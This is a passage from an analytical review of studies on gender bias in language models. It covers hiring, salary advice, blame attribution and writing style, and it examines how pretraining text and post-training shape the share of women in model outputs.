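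The hiring preference was less uniform than the average suggests. With gendered first names and the plain prompt, the difference between women and men was statistically significant in two of six models. When Gerszberg and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to uphold "diversity, equity, and inclusion" by evaluating everyone fairly, the difference became significant in five of the six. The number of queries was the same, so the instruction probably widened the gap in several models. Asking the models to explain their answers did not reliably help either, and it made them hire 15% to 40% fewer people overall. The paper's bias score is hard to interpret because it is based on p-values, which reflect the strength of the evidence for a difference, not its size.

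A much larger study of pay found a gap in the same direction. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made female and male versions of 2,484 résumés and had five models estimate a salary for each, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got a higher average estimate, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

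However, those versions also differed in wording. The men's résumés contained words such as "decisive" and the women's contained words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women this way. Keita and colleagues tested the effects of gender and wording separately on 300 résumés with four of the models. When the descriptions were identical, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the pay estimate in three of the four models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they acted as a senior expert. Replacing female-coded words with male-coded ones raised the estimate in all four models in both roles. Much of the pay gap therefore came from the wording, which would also affect a man whose résumé called him empathetic.

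### Studies in which men came out ahead

Several hiring studies found the opposite of Rozado's result. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, gave six freely available models 332,044 Indian job advertisements and asked which of two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", to interview. Most of the models favoured men. Ministral chose the woman 1.4% of the time and Llama 3.1 41%, but Gemma 2 chose her 87.3% of the time. The models also recommended men for jobs such as construction and women for jobs such as personal care.

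In *FAIRE* (2025), a résumé benchmark, GPT-4o ranked women higher, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked men higher, with an average rank of 1.11 for men and 1.89 for women, where 1 is best. An older kind of system, which ranks résumés by how similar their text is to a job description, also favoured men's names more often in a University of Washington study. *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026) reports that women's and men's names did equally well in only 37% of the study's 27 tests. According to Keita and colleagues, women's names did better in 11%, which leaves about 52% in which men's names did better.

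One explanation is that the direction of the bias changed as models developed. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 13 models real American job postings and invented candidates, shown one at a time, and asked for a yes or no on inviting each candidate to a phone interview. Each model judged 48,048 pairs of profiles that were identical apart from the name.

| Model | Release | Interview rate, men minus women | Pairs with different decisions |
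|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +1.92 points | 5.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −5.80 points | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | −1.85 points | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | −0.03 points | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −2.12 points | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | +0.11 points | 7.1% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model that significantly favoured men. Ten of the other twelve favoured women, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini showed no detectable gap. However, the last column shows that GPT-5.4 mini gave the two profiles different answers in about 7% of pairs, even with the temperature at 0. These differences cancelled out on average between women and men, but an applicant's name can still decide the outcome.

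The models' age cannot be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues' panel has only one model from 2023, so the reversal depends on a single case. The models that favoured men in the two 2025 studies mostly date from 2024, when the models in the panel already leaned towards women. The old models that Gerszberg and colleagues tested mostly favoured women in hiring.

The way a test signals gender also affects the results, mainly the size of the gap. In Rozado's experiment, removing the gender field lowered the share of women by 2.3 points. For two of the models that Gerszberg and colleagues tested, the pay gap was about twice as large with stated pronouns as with gendered names. Neither change reversed the direction of the gap.

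The task itself explains more. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi gave the models no résumés, only a job advertisement and the words "Mr." and "Ms." The models therefore had to choose which gender suits the job, much as in the pronoun tests where models match nurses with "she". Still, comparing studies that used different models can only suggest that the task matters. The research on salary advice offers better evidence because it allows a comparison of the same models on different tasks.

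### Advice on salary negotiations

*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024) varied the pronouns in requests to several versions of ChatGPT, and whether the employee or the employer was asking. Switching between employee and employer had a far larger effect than changing the pronouns, moving GPT-4o's average recommendation by about $22,000. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) stated the user's identity in the prompt and asked models what opening salary a specialist in Denver should request. According to Keita and colleagues' review, the paper tested three kinds of task and found the strongest bias in salary advice and negligible bias in answers to benchmark questions.

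Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, ran 86,000 queries in two experiments. In the first, the user stated their gender and asked an open question about negotiating a job offer. The models gave men salary targets $2,408 higher on average. The second experiment, which the researchers registered in advance, signalled gender only through names and pronouns. All four models recommended more for men, by $5,820 on average.

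The models behind that average varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, at $1,594. Each model answered 20,000 queries, so the three models other than Claude must have an average gap of about $2,500. Born and colleagues advise readers to rely more on the consistent direction of the gap than on the pooled figure.

Three of these four models were also in Gao and colleagues' interview test, where GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no gender gap and Llama 3.3 70B slightly favoured women. Yet all three advised women to ask for lower salaries than men. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, clearly favoured women in the Japanese hiring study but had the largest salary gap in favour of men. The prompts differed in other ways too, but this is strong evidence that no single "pro-female" or "pro-male" label fits a model.

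The advice also differed in content. In the open-ended experiment, advice to women contained 80% of the mentions of childcare support and 69% of the mentions of parental leave, while advice to men contained 61% of the mentions of stock options and 89% of the mentions of client engagement. In the second experiment, the models ranked 25 negotiable terms, placing remote work and parental leave higher for women, and equity and relocation assistance higher for men. Born and colleagues had 500 Americans rate how strongly each term suggests a breadwinner or a caregiver, and the models' gender differences closely followed these ratings (an absolute correlation of 0.71).

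One could object that the models are predicting real preferences, since women may on average care more about flexible hours. Born and colleagues reply that even an accurate average is a poor basis for advising someone who has said nothing about children or working hours, and they call such advice statistical discrimination. They add that preferences partly reflect the options people have had. The objection has some force for the list of terms, where a good guess could save the user time. It is much weaker for the salary target, because few people want to ask for less money, and a woman who follows the advice may start with a lower offer.

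### Blame in personal conflicts

*Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 scenarios in which the user describes their own bad behaviour and asks for an opinion. In one, the user has diverted money from the beekeeping business they run with a partner. Each scenario has two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman". Ten models replied, and one of them, Gemini 3 Pro, also estimated how many punitive words each reply contained and how fully it blamed the user, among other things.

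All ten models were harsher on men. In conflicts between partners, the score for full blame was 23 points higher for men on average, and replies to men contained 3.3 more punitive words. Replies to women contained more sympathetic explanation. In public conflicts, such as taking credit for a colleague's work, the score for full blame was only about 6 points higher for men.

| Full blame | Partner conflicts, man | Partner conflicts, woman | Public conflicts, man | Public conflicts, woman |
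|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2% | 67.9% | 78.2% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9% | 66.6% | 61.4% | 51.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.2% | 61.0% | 71.4% | 66.1% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 76.7% | 39.3% | 70.9% | 68.2% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 95.7% | 88.2% | 84.3% | 82.5% |

The choice of evaluator does not seem to explain the gap. When Si and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-5.4, the direction of the gap stayed the same in 97.5% of comparisons. Three people who compared 200 pairs of replies without knowing the user's gender mostly agreed with Gemini about which reply was harsher. Within the Qwen3 model family, larger models had larger gaps, and step-by-step reasoning did not reliably reduce them.

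In the partner scenarios, though, changing the user from a man to a woman also changes the partner from a girlfriend to a boyfriend. The models might be harsher on men who do wrong, or on anyone who wrongs a woman.

Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, tested how each person's gender affects whom models blame in a dispute. They took 11,270 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and rewrote each one with all four combinations of the narrator's and the other person's gender. Making the narrator a woman reduced the odds that the narrator was blamed by 9% to 52%, depending on the model. Making the other person a woman multiplied those odds by between 2.7 and 9.2. In one dispute, the narrator refused to move near their partner's university because of the cost. All four models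 excused a man who refused to move for his boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend.

The effect on verdicts was smaller than these odds may suggest. Changing one person's gender altered only 5% to 19% of verdicts, because the models excused the narrator in most disputes whatever the genders. Of those changes, 64% to 73% favoured women. Even so, the result suggests that much of the partner gap in GAMA-Bench comes from the gender of the person wronged. The public conflicts, where the other person has no stated gender, are a better guide to how models treat the wrongdoer's gender.

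The data support, at best partially, the argument that the harsher replies are justified because a man who mistreats a woman is, on average, more physically dangerous. The models' assessments of severity did differ most in the scenarios with minor violence. But the gap in full blame was larger for invasions of privacy (26 points) and financial control (21) than for minor violence (19), so physical danger cannot explain most of that gap.

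### When the user's wording suggests a gender

All of these tests specify or imply someone's gender. In a Johns Hopkins University study, *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) instead tested whether models respond differently to writing styles more common among women. They took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles. One version added hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives ("lovely") and "we" in place of "I", while the other removed these features. Four models, none of them recent, then answered both versions.

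The style more common among women generally led to replies that were less formal and easier to read, with shorter words. The effect was clearest for emails and job applications. Signing the prompt with a woman's or a man's name made almost no difference, so removing names from prompts would not solve the problem. The paper also describes the replies as shorter, but the difference in word count was significant only for GPT-4's emails.

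The models may simply have been matching the user's style. Van Koevering and Field argue against this because the complexity of a prompt predicted at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the replies. But that figure covers all variation among the replies, so it does not show how much of the gap between the two styles comes from matching. The rewriting may also have changed the request. In the paper's example, "Let's compose an email together" led the model to start with friendly remarks about working on a draft, which would make a reply less formal even if the email itself were just as good.

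Whether a simpler email is worse is also debatable. Van Koevering told Dunham that when the team asked an AI which of two outputs seemed more authoritative and competent, it mostly chose the one from the style more common among men. The team did not ask human colleagues, who might prefer the plainer version.

Newer models still react to such wording, though not always as older ones do. Parikh (*This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, 2026) tested 106 models and found that nearly all agreed with a user more often after a tentative ending ("maybe?") than after a confident one ("right?"). Compared with a plain question, "right?" made older models agree more and newer ones agree less. Parikh did not study gender, but the reversal suggests that the Johns Hopkins results may not hold for current models.

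### From swap tests to real use

A swap test is good evidence of cause because, if the answers differ consistently over thousands of trials, the changed name or pronoun made the difference. Even a small gap can matter when a model screens many people. If an employer used GPT-4o mini to screen 10,000 women and 10,000 equally qualified men, a gap of 1.85 percentage points would mean about 185 more interviews for the women.

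It is much less certain that a real employer would see that gap. Real women and men do not submit identical résumés, and Keita and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary differences in wording can matter more than names. A test that holds the wording fixed would not measure this effect. Real candidates also usually differ in qualifications, so there are fewer near-ties in which gender could change the outcome.

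Real systems have their own prompts, cut-off scores and human reviewers, any of which could shrink or enlarge a gap. Karvonen and Marks, cited by Keita and colleagues, found that adding realistic details about hiring produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favour of women and Black candidates. That is larger than any gender gap in Gao and colleagues' simpler test, so artificial prompts do not necessarily exaggerate the problem.

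Evidence is missing on what people do with the advice they get. Born and colleagues did not observe any negotiations, although they cite decades of research showing that people's expectations affect how they bargain. Users may never mention their gender, or may ignore a salary target that seems low. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice cannot see what it would have told a person of another gender, whereas an employer can compare the women and men its software selected.

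## How much of the pattern comes from the training text?

Training text probably explains much of how a base model writes about women and men at work, but it cannot by itself explain how a finished assistant writes about them. The base version of OLMo, an open model, wrote mostly about men, which matches its training text. The fully tuned version wrote about women far more often than they appear in that text.

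Society shapes what people write, and that text shapes the model. Evidence for one of these links is not evidence for the other, because a model could exaggerate the gender patterns in a corpus that matches the labour market, or accurately reproduce those in a corpus that is already skewed.

### From society to text

The early evidence came from word embeddings. Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases* explains that an embedding places each word at a point in a 300-dimensional space, so that words with similar meanings lie close together. The software works out these positions from text alone, so if "nurse" lies closer to "she" than to "he", it is because of how people have used those words.

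Psychologists have found biases in people using the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people pair words, such as women's names with words about family. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan reproduced a range of these biases using only the positions of words in an embedding trained on web text.

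*Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* applied a similar method to Wikipedia text in 82 languages and general web text in 75. For each language, it measured whether words for men lie closer than words for women to career words relative to family words, and to mathematics and science words relative to arts words. The stereotypes were stronger in richer and more individualistic countries, so the strength of the bias a model learns may depend on the language of its training text.

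In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) compared word embeddings with employment data. They scored each occupation by how much closer its word was to words for women than to words for men. In an embedding trained on Google News articles, women's share of each job, on a logarithmic scale, explained 46% of the variation in these scores. Jobs with roughly equal numbers of women and men scored close to zero.

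The relationship also held in American texts from each decade between 1910 and 1990, and it changed little over that time. For example, a score of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce about 12% female in every decade. As women entered more occupations after the 1950s, the average score moved towards zero.

However, the embeddings followed stereotypes more closely than employment. Garg and colleagues also had online workers' ratings of how male or female each occupation seems. Among occupations with both kinds of data, the ratings explained 66% of the variation in the scores, and women's share of the job explained 41%. When the researchers used both to predict the scores, only the ratings remained significant. The raters may not represent the American public, and they may have absorbed their stereotypes partly from the same kinds of text.

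Chen and colleagues found something similar in chatbots' stories, where the ranking of occupations was closer to people's ratings than to employment data. The models may therefore have learned this closeness to stereotypes from their training text rather than added it.

### Where text and the workforce differ

Text also differs from the workforce in how often women appear at all. Fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies are about women, according to a 2021 source that Thaler and colleagues cite, so a model trains on many more examples of notable men than of notable women. The imbalance may accurately reflect history, since many of the biographies cover people who lived when most professions excluded women.

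*Gender bias in machine learning* (Menis–Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) compared text with the workforce more directly. The study used about 131,000 English texts from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and from a dataset used to train translation software. A language model found the occupations in each text, and other software looked for pronouns that revealed the person's gender. The table converts the study's counts into percentages and compares them with British employment figures.

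| Occupational group | Women in the UK workforce | Women in the texts | Mentions with a known gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 37% | 20% | 171 |
| Professionals | 49% | 40% | 272 |
| Technicians and associate professionals | 52% | 18% | 390 |
| Clerical support workers | 70% | 39% | 107 |
| Service and sales workers | 67% | 55% | 316 |
| Craft and related trades | 4% | 33% | 12 |
| Plant and machine operators | 12% | 74% | 31 |

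In the five larger groups, women appeared less often in the texts than in the workforce. The last two rows show the reverse, but together they include only 43 mentions. The software could identify a gender for just 5.5% of the occupations in the English texts, and those cases may not be typical. The texts also come from many countries, so the British workforce is an imperfect comparison.

### Women as younger than men

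Text and images can also distort what people of each gender are like. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, studied nearly 1.4 million online images and videos and found that women consistently looked younger than men. In datasets that recorded celebrities' real ages, the women were also younger, by an average of 6.5 years on the film site IMDb, 5.35 years in Google Images and 3.27 years on Wikipedia.

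The US census shows no systematic age difference between women and men at work. Census data do not give age and gender together for each occupation, so Guilbeault and colleagues matched 867 kinds of people in Google Images to census categories and compared whole industries. The age gaps in the images and in the census were only weakly correlated (0.13). In sales, production and service work, women were older than men in every census year examined, but the men were older in the images.

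The celebrity figures are weaker evidence of distortion, because the film industry may actually employ younger women and older men. In that case the images accurately show a biased industry, and error arises only if people or models generalize from celebrities to everyone else.

The same association appears in language models. In GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, Guilbeault and colleagues measured how male and how old the model's representations of 3,495 kinds of people were, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the two. Eight other language models showed similar patterns. This correlation probably overstates the distortion, because it covers roles such as "intern" and "chairman of the board", and people in senior roles really are older and more often men. The associations in GPT-2 Large also helped predict real age differences in the census.

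Comparing résumés for the same occupation avoids this problem. Guilbeault and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, to write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, half under women's names and half under men's. They matched the names for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. In the résumés, the women were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. When the name and gender were left to the model, the men were 1.3 years older than the women.

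The training text is a plausible source of the gap, because the study shows that online media contain an age bias and that ChatGPT has a similar one. The résumés do not show that the text caused the gap, because GPT-4o mini went through post-training as well as pretraining, and OpenAI has not published the data for either.

Media can also change what people believe. Guilbeault and colleagues had 459 Americans search Google for pictures. Some searched for pictures of occupations and then estimated the average age of people in each one, while a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples. Compared with the control group, people who had picked an image of a woman guessed 1.75 years lower, and those who had picked one of a man guessed 0.64 years higher. If people then write what they believe, distortions in current media can end up in future training text.

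### From text to model

Testing the second link requires a model whose training corpus is public. Thaler and colleagues used OLMo 7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and its corpus Dolma, which contains about three trillion tokens. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved a sample of 100,000 documents and counted how often gendered words such as "he", "husband" and "sister" appeared in the same sentence as the occupation.

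Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" was the most female, at 84.8%. Most occupations had a smaller share of women in Dolma than in the American workforce. The male skew was strongest in construction, computing, engineering and management.

Next, the researchers had the base model and two tuned versions write about the same occupations. OLMo 7B SFT had trained on example answers, and OLMo 7B Instruct had also trained on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Each model responded to 23 prompts per occupation under four sampling settings, 50 times each, producing more than three million texts. The skew score below is the total variation distance from an equal split, averaged over occupations.

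| | Skew score | Average share of women, compared with the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma corpus | 0.25 | |
| OLMo 7B (base) | 0.35 | 8.5 points lower |
| OLMo 7B SFT | 0.21 | 10.5 points higher |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 0.25 | 27.1 points higher |

Occupations with more women in Dolma, the base model's training corpus, generally had more women in the model's output, and this correlation was strong for every prompt and sampling setting. The output was also more skewed than the corpus, which Thaler and colleagues interpret as amplification.

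The Instruct model and the corpus have the same skew score only because the score ignores direction. The corpus mostly under-represents women, while the Instruct model over-represents them in most occupations.

The increase also varied by occupation. Compared with the corpus, the Instruct model's share of women was 51 points higher in architecture and engineering and 44 in legal occupations, but only 10 points higher in construction and 7 in installation and repair, so manual jobs remained comparatively male. The correlation with the corpus was much weaker in the tuned models than in the base model.

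### Can the tuning data explain the change?

Thaler and colleagues also counted gendered words in the data used for tuning. In the example answers, 61% of the gendered words near occupations were male and 39% were female, a more even split than in Dolma. Near installation and repair occupations, 52% were female. They suggest that this balance may explain why the tuned models wrote about more women.

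The training text can explain only part of the change. A model that copied a mixture of 39% women would move closer to an equal split but not past it. Yet for many occupations, the Instruct model wrote mostly about women.

The pairs of chosen and rejected answers may explain the rest. Both sets leaned male, but the average imbalance was 12.8% in the chosen answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. If the chosen answers contain relatively more women, training on such pairs can raise the share of women in the model's outputs beyond the proportion in the chosen answers, because the method sets no limit there. Thaler and colleagues did not test this by training on altered pairs, and the stage-by-stage study of Olmo 3 by Gadhia and colleagues is better suited to finding where the change occurs.

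The base and tuned models also received different kinds of prompts, which weakens the comparison between them. The base model completed openings such as "On a typical day, the plumber", while the tuned models followed instructions such as "Describe a specific person who is a plumber." Asking for a specific person may itself change which gender a model gives that person, so tuning may not explain the whole 27-point increase.

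### Why a model might exaggerate its training text

It is puzzling that a base model would amplify gender bias, because pretraining rewards it for matching the proportions in its corpus, and a perfectly trained model would reproduce them. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) raises this puzzle about image generators, and it applies equally to text.

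One possible cause is a low temperature, which makes a likely pronoun even likelier, as in the florist example. In general, if the model gives "he" probability p and "she" probability 1 − p, temperature T changes the probability of "he" to:

p′ = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

If p is 0.9, this gives:

| Temperature | Probability of "he" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 0.7 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 99% |
| 0 (always the likeliest word) | 100% |

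The output can therefore be more skewed than the corpus even if the model has learned the corpus perfectly. Other settings, such as top-p sampling, can have the same effect. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely words, adding them in order until their probabilities reach a chosen total. If that total is 0.9 and "he" alone has a probability of 0.9, "she" can never appear.

In this study, though, sampling mattered little. Thaler and colleagues tested temperatures of 1 and 0.7, top-p sampling at 0.9, and sampling from only the 40 most likely words. The base model was more skewed than the corpus under all four settings. At temperature 1 with no words excluded, the software draws each word with exactly the probability the model assigns it, so sampling cannot have caused the gap there.

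The finding that sampling settings and prompt type explained less than 3% of the variation is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the variation comes from large differences between occupations. Suppose women's shares have a standard deviation of 20 points across occupations, and one of the four settings lowers every share by six points. That drop would matter to anyone using the model, but would explain less than 2% of the variation. The researchers also did not test temperature 0, where the effect should be greatest.

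The results by sector also suggest a general shift towards men rather than an effect of sampling. Sampling at a low temperature would make mostly female jobs more female as well as mostly male jobs more male. But personal care, which leaned towards women in Dolma with a score of 0.08, was almost balanced in the base model's output, at 0.02. Women's share rose in only one sector, cleaning, and by less than three points. This evidence is not conclusive, because each sector combines several occupations.

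### Is the amplification real?

The base model may also look more skewed than its corpus because the researchers counted the two differently. They kept a model-generated text only if all its gendered words pointed to the same gender, but in the corpus they counted gendered words in individual sentences.

Discarding texts that contain both male and female words can create a skew even if the model adds none. Suppose 30% of the gendered words in a set of texts are female, and each text contains two such words, chosen independently. Both words are female in 9% of the texts and male in 49%, so only 16% of the texts that remain are about women. The real effect must be smaller, because the pronouns in a text usually refer to the same person and so are not independent.

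Counting words that appear near each other also introduces errors. *Sexist textbooks*, a study of schoolbooks from 34 countries, gives the example "he went to the doctor", which counts as a male doctor though it doesn't give the doctor's gender. Such errors make occupations in the corpus look more alike in gender than they are. They should be rarer in the model's output, because the prompts make the doctor the subject of the text. The output could therefore look more stereotyped than the corpus even if the model had copied it exactly.

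The best evidence that such mismatches matter comes from image generation. Seshadri and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, a model that draws pictures from written descriptions, to generate pictures for 62 occupations from four simple prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They then measured how much further the share of women was from 50% in these pictures than in the captioned images of the model's public training set.

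At first, the model seemed to amplify the bias by 12.6 percentage points. But almost 60% of the captions stated the person's gender, while none of the prompts did. People also tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. For example, captions gave the gender for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones.

For engineers, this difference accounted for the whole gap. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those in the generated pictures. But among training images whose captions did not mention gender, women also made up 10%. The model had apparently learned what people mean when they write "engineer" and nothing more. When Seshadri and colleagues made the comparison fairer across all the occupations, most of the amplification disappeared:

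| Comparison | Amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.6 points |
| Only captions that do not mention gender | 8.7 points |
| Only captions worded most like the prompt | 6.8 points |
| Both restrictions together | 4.4 points |
| The captions themselves used as prompts | 0.7 points |

The last figure slightly understates the model's amplification because it includes captions that state a gender, such as "female mechanic". For those, the model only has to follow the instruction, and it drew the stated gender 98% of the time. For captions that did not mention gender, amplification was 2.1 points, still far below the original figure.

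The same problem could affect the OLMo study. If people write "a female plumber" more often than "a male plumber", a count of gendered words near "plumber" will find more women than the word implies when used alone. None of the prompts mentioned gender, so the base model may simply have reproduced the pattern found in text that leaves gender unstated. Thaler and colleagues cite the image study as evidence that biased captions affect a model's output, but they did not match their corpus sentences to their prompts.

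Nobody knows how much of the gap between 0.25 and 0.35 would remain after such matching, because results for an image model can't be used to estimate the figure for text. There is strong evidence that the base model reproduces the male skew of its corpus, but only weak evidence that it makes the skew worse.

### What a correlation leaves open

A base model learns about jobs from text, so its stereotypes must, in a broad sense, come from its training data. It is much less clear which features of the text matter. The model might learn to associate plumbers with men from sentences that pair "plumber" with "he", or it might learn that men do physical work and apply this to any job that involves pipes and tools.

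A correlation cannot separate these explanations, because they predict nearly the same ranking of occupations. Jobs that appear with "he" also tend to appear with descriptions, names and settings that people associate with men. Changing the pronouns in sentences about plumbers would work well if the first explanation were right, but might do little if the second were.

An experiment could distinguish these explanations by training otherwise identical models on different versions of the same corpus. In one version, for example, half of the men in sentences about plumbers could be changed to women. If the model trained on that version described more plumbers as women but no other workers, it would be relying on direct pairings. If it also described more electricians as women, it would be generalising from one job to others. If its descriptions of both jobs barely changed, it would be relying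 on other clues.

The experiment could also settle whether models amplify the gender imbalance in their training text. Researchers could train several models on corpora in which women make up 10%, 30% and 50% of the plumbers, and give each model the same prompts. Any counting error would affect all the models similarly, so the differences between them would still be informative. If raising women's share in the corpus from 10% to 30% raised their share in the output by only five points, the models would not simply be copying proportions.

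Such experiments are expensive, so researchers would probably use smaller models or alter only the last part of pretraining, and the results might not hold for a large model. Researchers have used the general approach before. Seshadri and colleagues cite several studies of the causal effect of training data, including Longpre and colleagues' work on how the choice of pretraining data affects a model's performance.

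Outside researchers cannot even repeat the correlation for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because the companies do not publish their training data. Guilbeault told Stanford's business school that human-written text is the likely source of ChatGPT's age bias, but that the bias's specific origin is hard to pinpoint (Reese, *AI and Online Images Are Reflecting Flawed Views of Working Women*, 2025).

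## Why do many finished models write more women than the workforce contains?

In Olmo 3, the open model whose intermediate versions anyone can test, the share of women rises during post-training, but nobody has established why. The fine-tuning data contain only slightly more female words than male ones, and there is little direct evidence for the other proposed explanations.

### One model at four stages

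Gadhia and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 as a base model and again after SFT, DPO and RLVR. They asked each version for short life stories about people in 15 occupations, with and without a university degree. Half of the 19,200 stories came from prompts that stated the person's gender. The other half came from prompts that left gender unspecified, and these stories show how the share of women changed between versions.

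The study reports the change as odds ratios. The odds of a female character are the number of women divided by the number of men. If a model writes 50 of 100 gardeners as women, the odds are 1. An odds ratio of 3 triples those odds, giving 75 women and 25 men. The same ratio adds fewer women when a job starts out heavily male, raising 5 in 100 to about 14.

The last two columns of the table apply the study's odds ratios to two invented starting points.

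| Stage | Odds ratio, compared with the base model | 95% confidence interval | Job that starts at 5% women | Job that starts at 50% women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 11% | 70% |
| DPO | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 13% | 73% |
| RLVR | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 14% | 76% |

Gadhia and colleagues describe a steady increase, but the intervals overlap so much that DPO and RLVR may have added little or nothing. About three quarters of the total rise, measured on a logarithmic scale, was already present after SFT. They cite Bhatia and colleagues, who found that SFT also causes most of the change in the values a model expresses.

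The step from the base model to SFT is also the hardest to interpret, because the prompt changed along with the model. The base model continued an opening that began "I am thinking of someone", while the later versions were instructed to think of someone and write about them. The wordings are similar, but some of the 2.31 may come from the prompt. The later versions all received the same prompt, and the differences between them are small.

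Carpenters and mechanics stayed male at every stage. The odds that a carpenter was a woman were 0.006 times the odds for an artist, and the odds for a mechanic were 0.016 times those for an artist. If 80% of a model's artists were women, the odds ratios would make about 2% of its carpenters, 6% of its mechanics and 97% of its nurses women. In all but the most male-dominated jobs, the model wrote about more women than the US workforce contains, and the gap grew with each stage. The share of women therefore rose, but the jobs kept their stereotypical order from most male to most female. A university degree also doubled the odds that the character was a woman.

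### When the prompt states the gender

Post-training had a different effect on stories when the prompt gave the person's gender. To measure how much the stories varied in content, Gadhia and colleagues converted each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaged the distances between the lists. The table shows the change from the base model, in standard deviations.

| Stage | Stories about men | Stories about women |
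|---|---|---|
| SFT | +0.99 | +0.27 |
| DPO | +0.69 | +0.03 (not significant) |
| RLVR | +0.84 | +0.13 (not significant) |

In the base model, stories about women were 0.23 standard deviations more varied than stories about men. By the end of post-training, they were about half a standard deviation less varied. The measure does not show what the stories about women had in common, so it is unclear whether they converged on a stereotype or on something harmless.

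This pattern did not appear when the model chose the gender itself. In that setting, stories about women gained at least as much variety as stories about men, and the difference between the two settings was statistically very clear. Specifying a woman in the prompt seems to narrow what the finished model writes, even though the same model often chooses a woman unprompted and writes about her with as much variety as about a man.

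The stories also became less positive after post-training, but the drop was smaller for women. How positive the stories were depended much more on occupation than on gender. The difference between stories about teachers and stories about mechanics was about ten times the gender difference in the base model.

### What the fine-tuning data contain

Gadhia and colleagues conclude that the gender balance of the SFT data, a set of about 2.1 million example conversations, does not explain the shift. They counted 2,412,130 female words and 2,239,724 male ones, so about 52% of the gendered words are female. Most mentions of the 15 occupations, however, were male. A model that copied either proportion would not write 70% or 80% women.

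That conclusion is reasonable for the totals, but the data could still matter in ways the audit did not capture. The classifier labeled each worker's gender using only the users' messages. Fine-tuning usually trains a model to produce the answers, so the job count omits the text that probably matters most. Stories about invented people may also be a small part of the data, so even if most of their main characters were women, a count over the whole collection could easily miss it.

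The model may also have trained on data outside the audit at this stage. Ettinger and colleagues found that an intermediate version of the assistant scored better if it first trained on examples of step-by-step reasoning. If the version that Gadhia and colleagues tested was trained this way, their audit covered only one of two relevant datasets.

### Preference data and reward models

Preference training could raise the share of women if the chosen answers contained more women than the rejected ones, as they did in the data for the first OLMo. It was probably not the main cause in Olmo 3, because most of the rise came before DPO, the preference training step.

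Companies that use RLHF train a reward model to score answers, and a reward model that gave higher scores to answers with female characters would push the assistant towards writing more of them. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested freely available reward models for gender preferences. One of their tests used 240 pairs of sentences about people at work that differed only in whether the pronoun was male or female. The five models they studied closely did not all favor the same gender.

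In another test, the reward models chose between a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of a text. The leading models avoided stereotypes about race and religion but favored those about gender and occupations. Across 24 models, those with higher scores on a standard quality benchmark tended to avoid gender stereotypes slightly less (a correlation of −0.37). None of this suggests a general preference for women. However, OpenAI and Google may use quite different reward models, and scoring a single sentence differs from scoring a story.

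*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that its reward model usually gave an identical answer a higher score when the prompt specified a man, favouring the male version in 73.8% of pairs. This seems to be stronger evidence against a preference for women, but it has little bearing on which characters a model learns to write, because GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt. A bonus for every answer to a prompt about a man therefore cancels out. A better test would give a reward model one neutral request and two stories that differ only in the main character's gender.

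### Text written by earlier models

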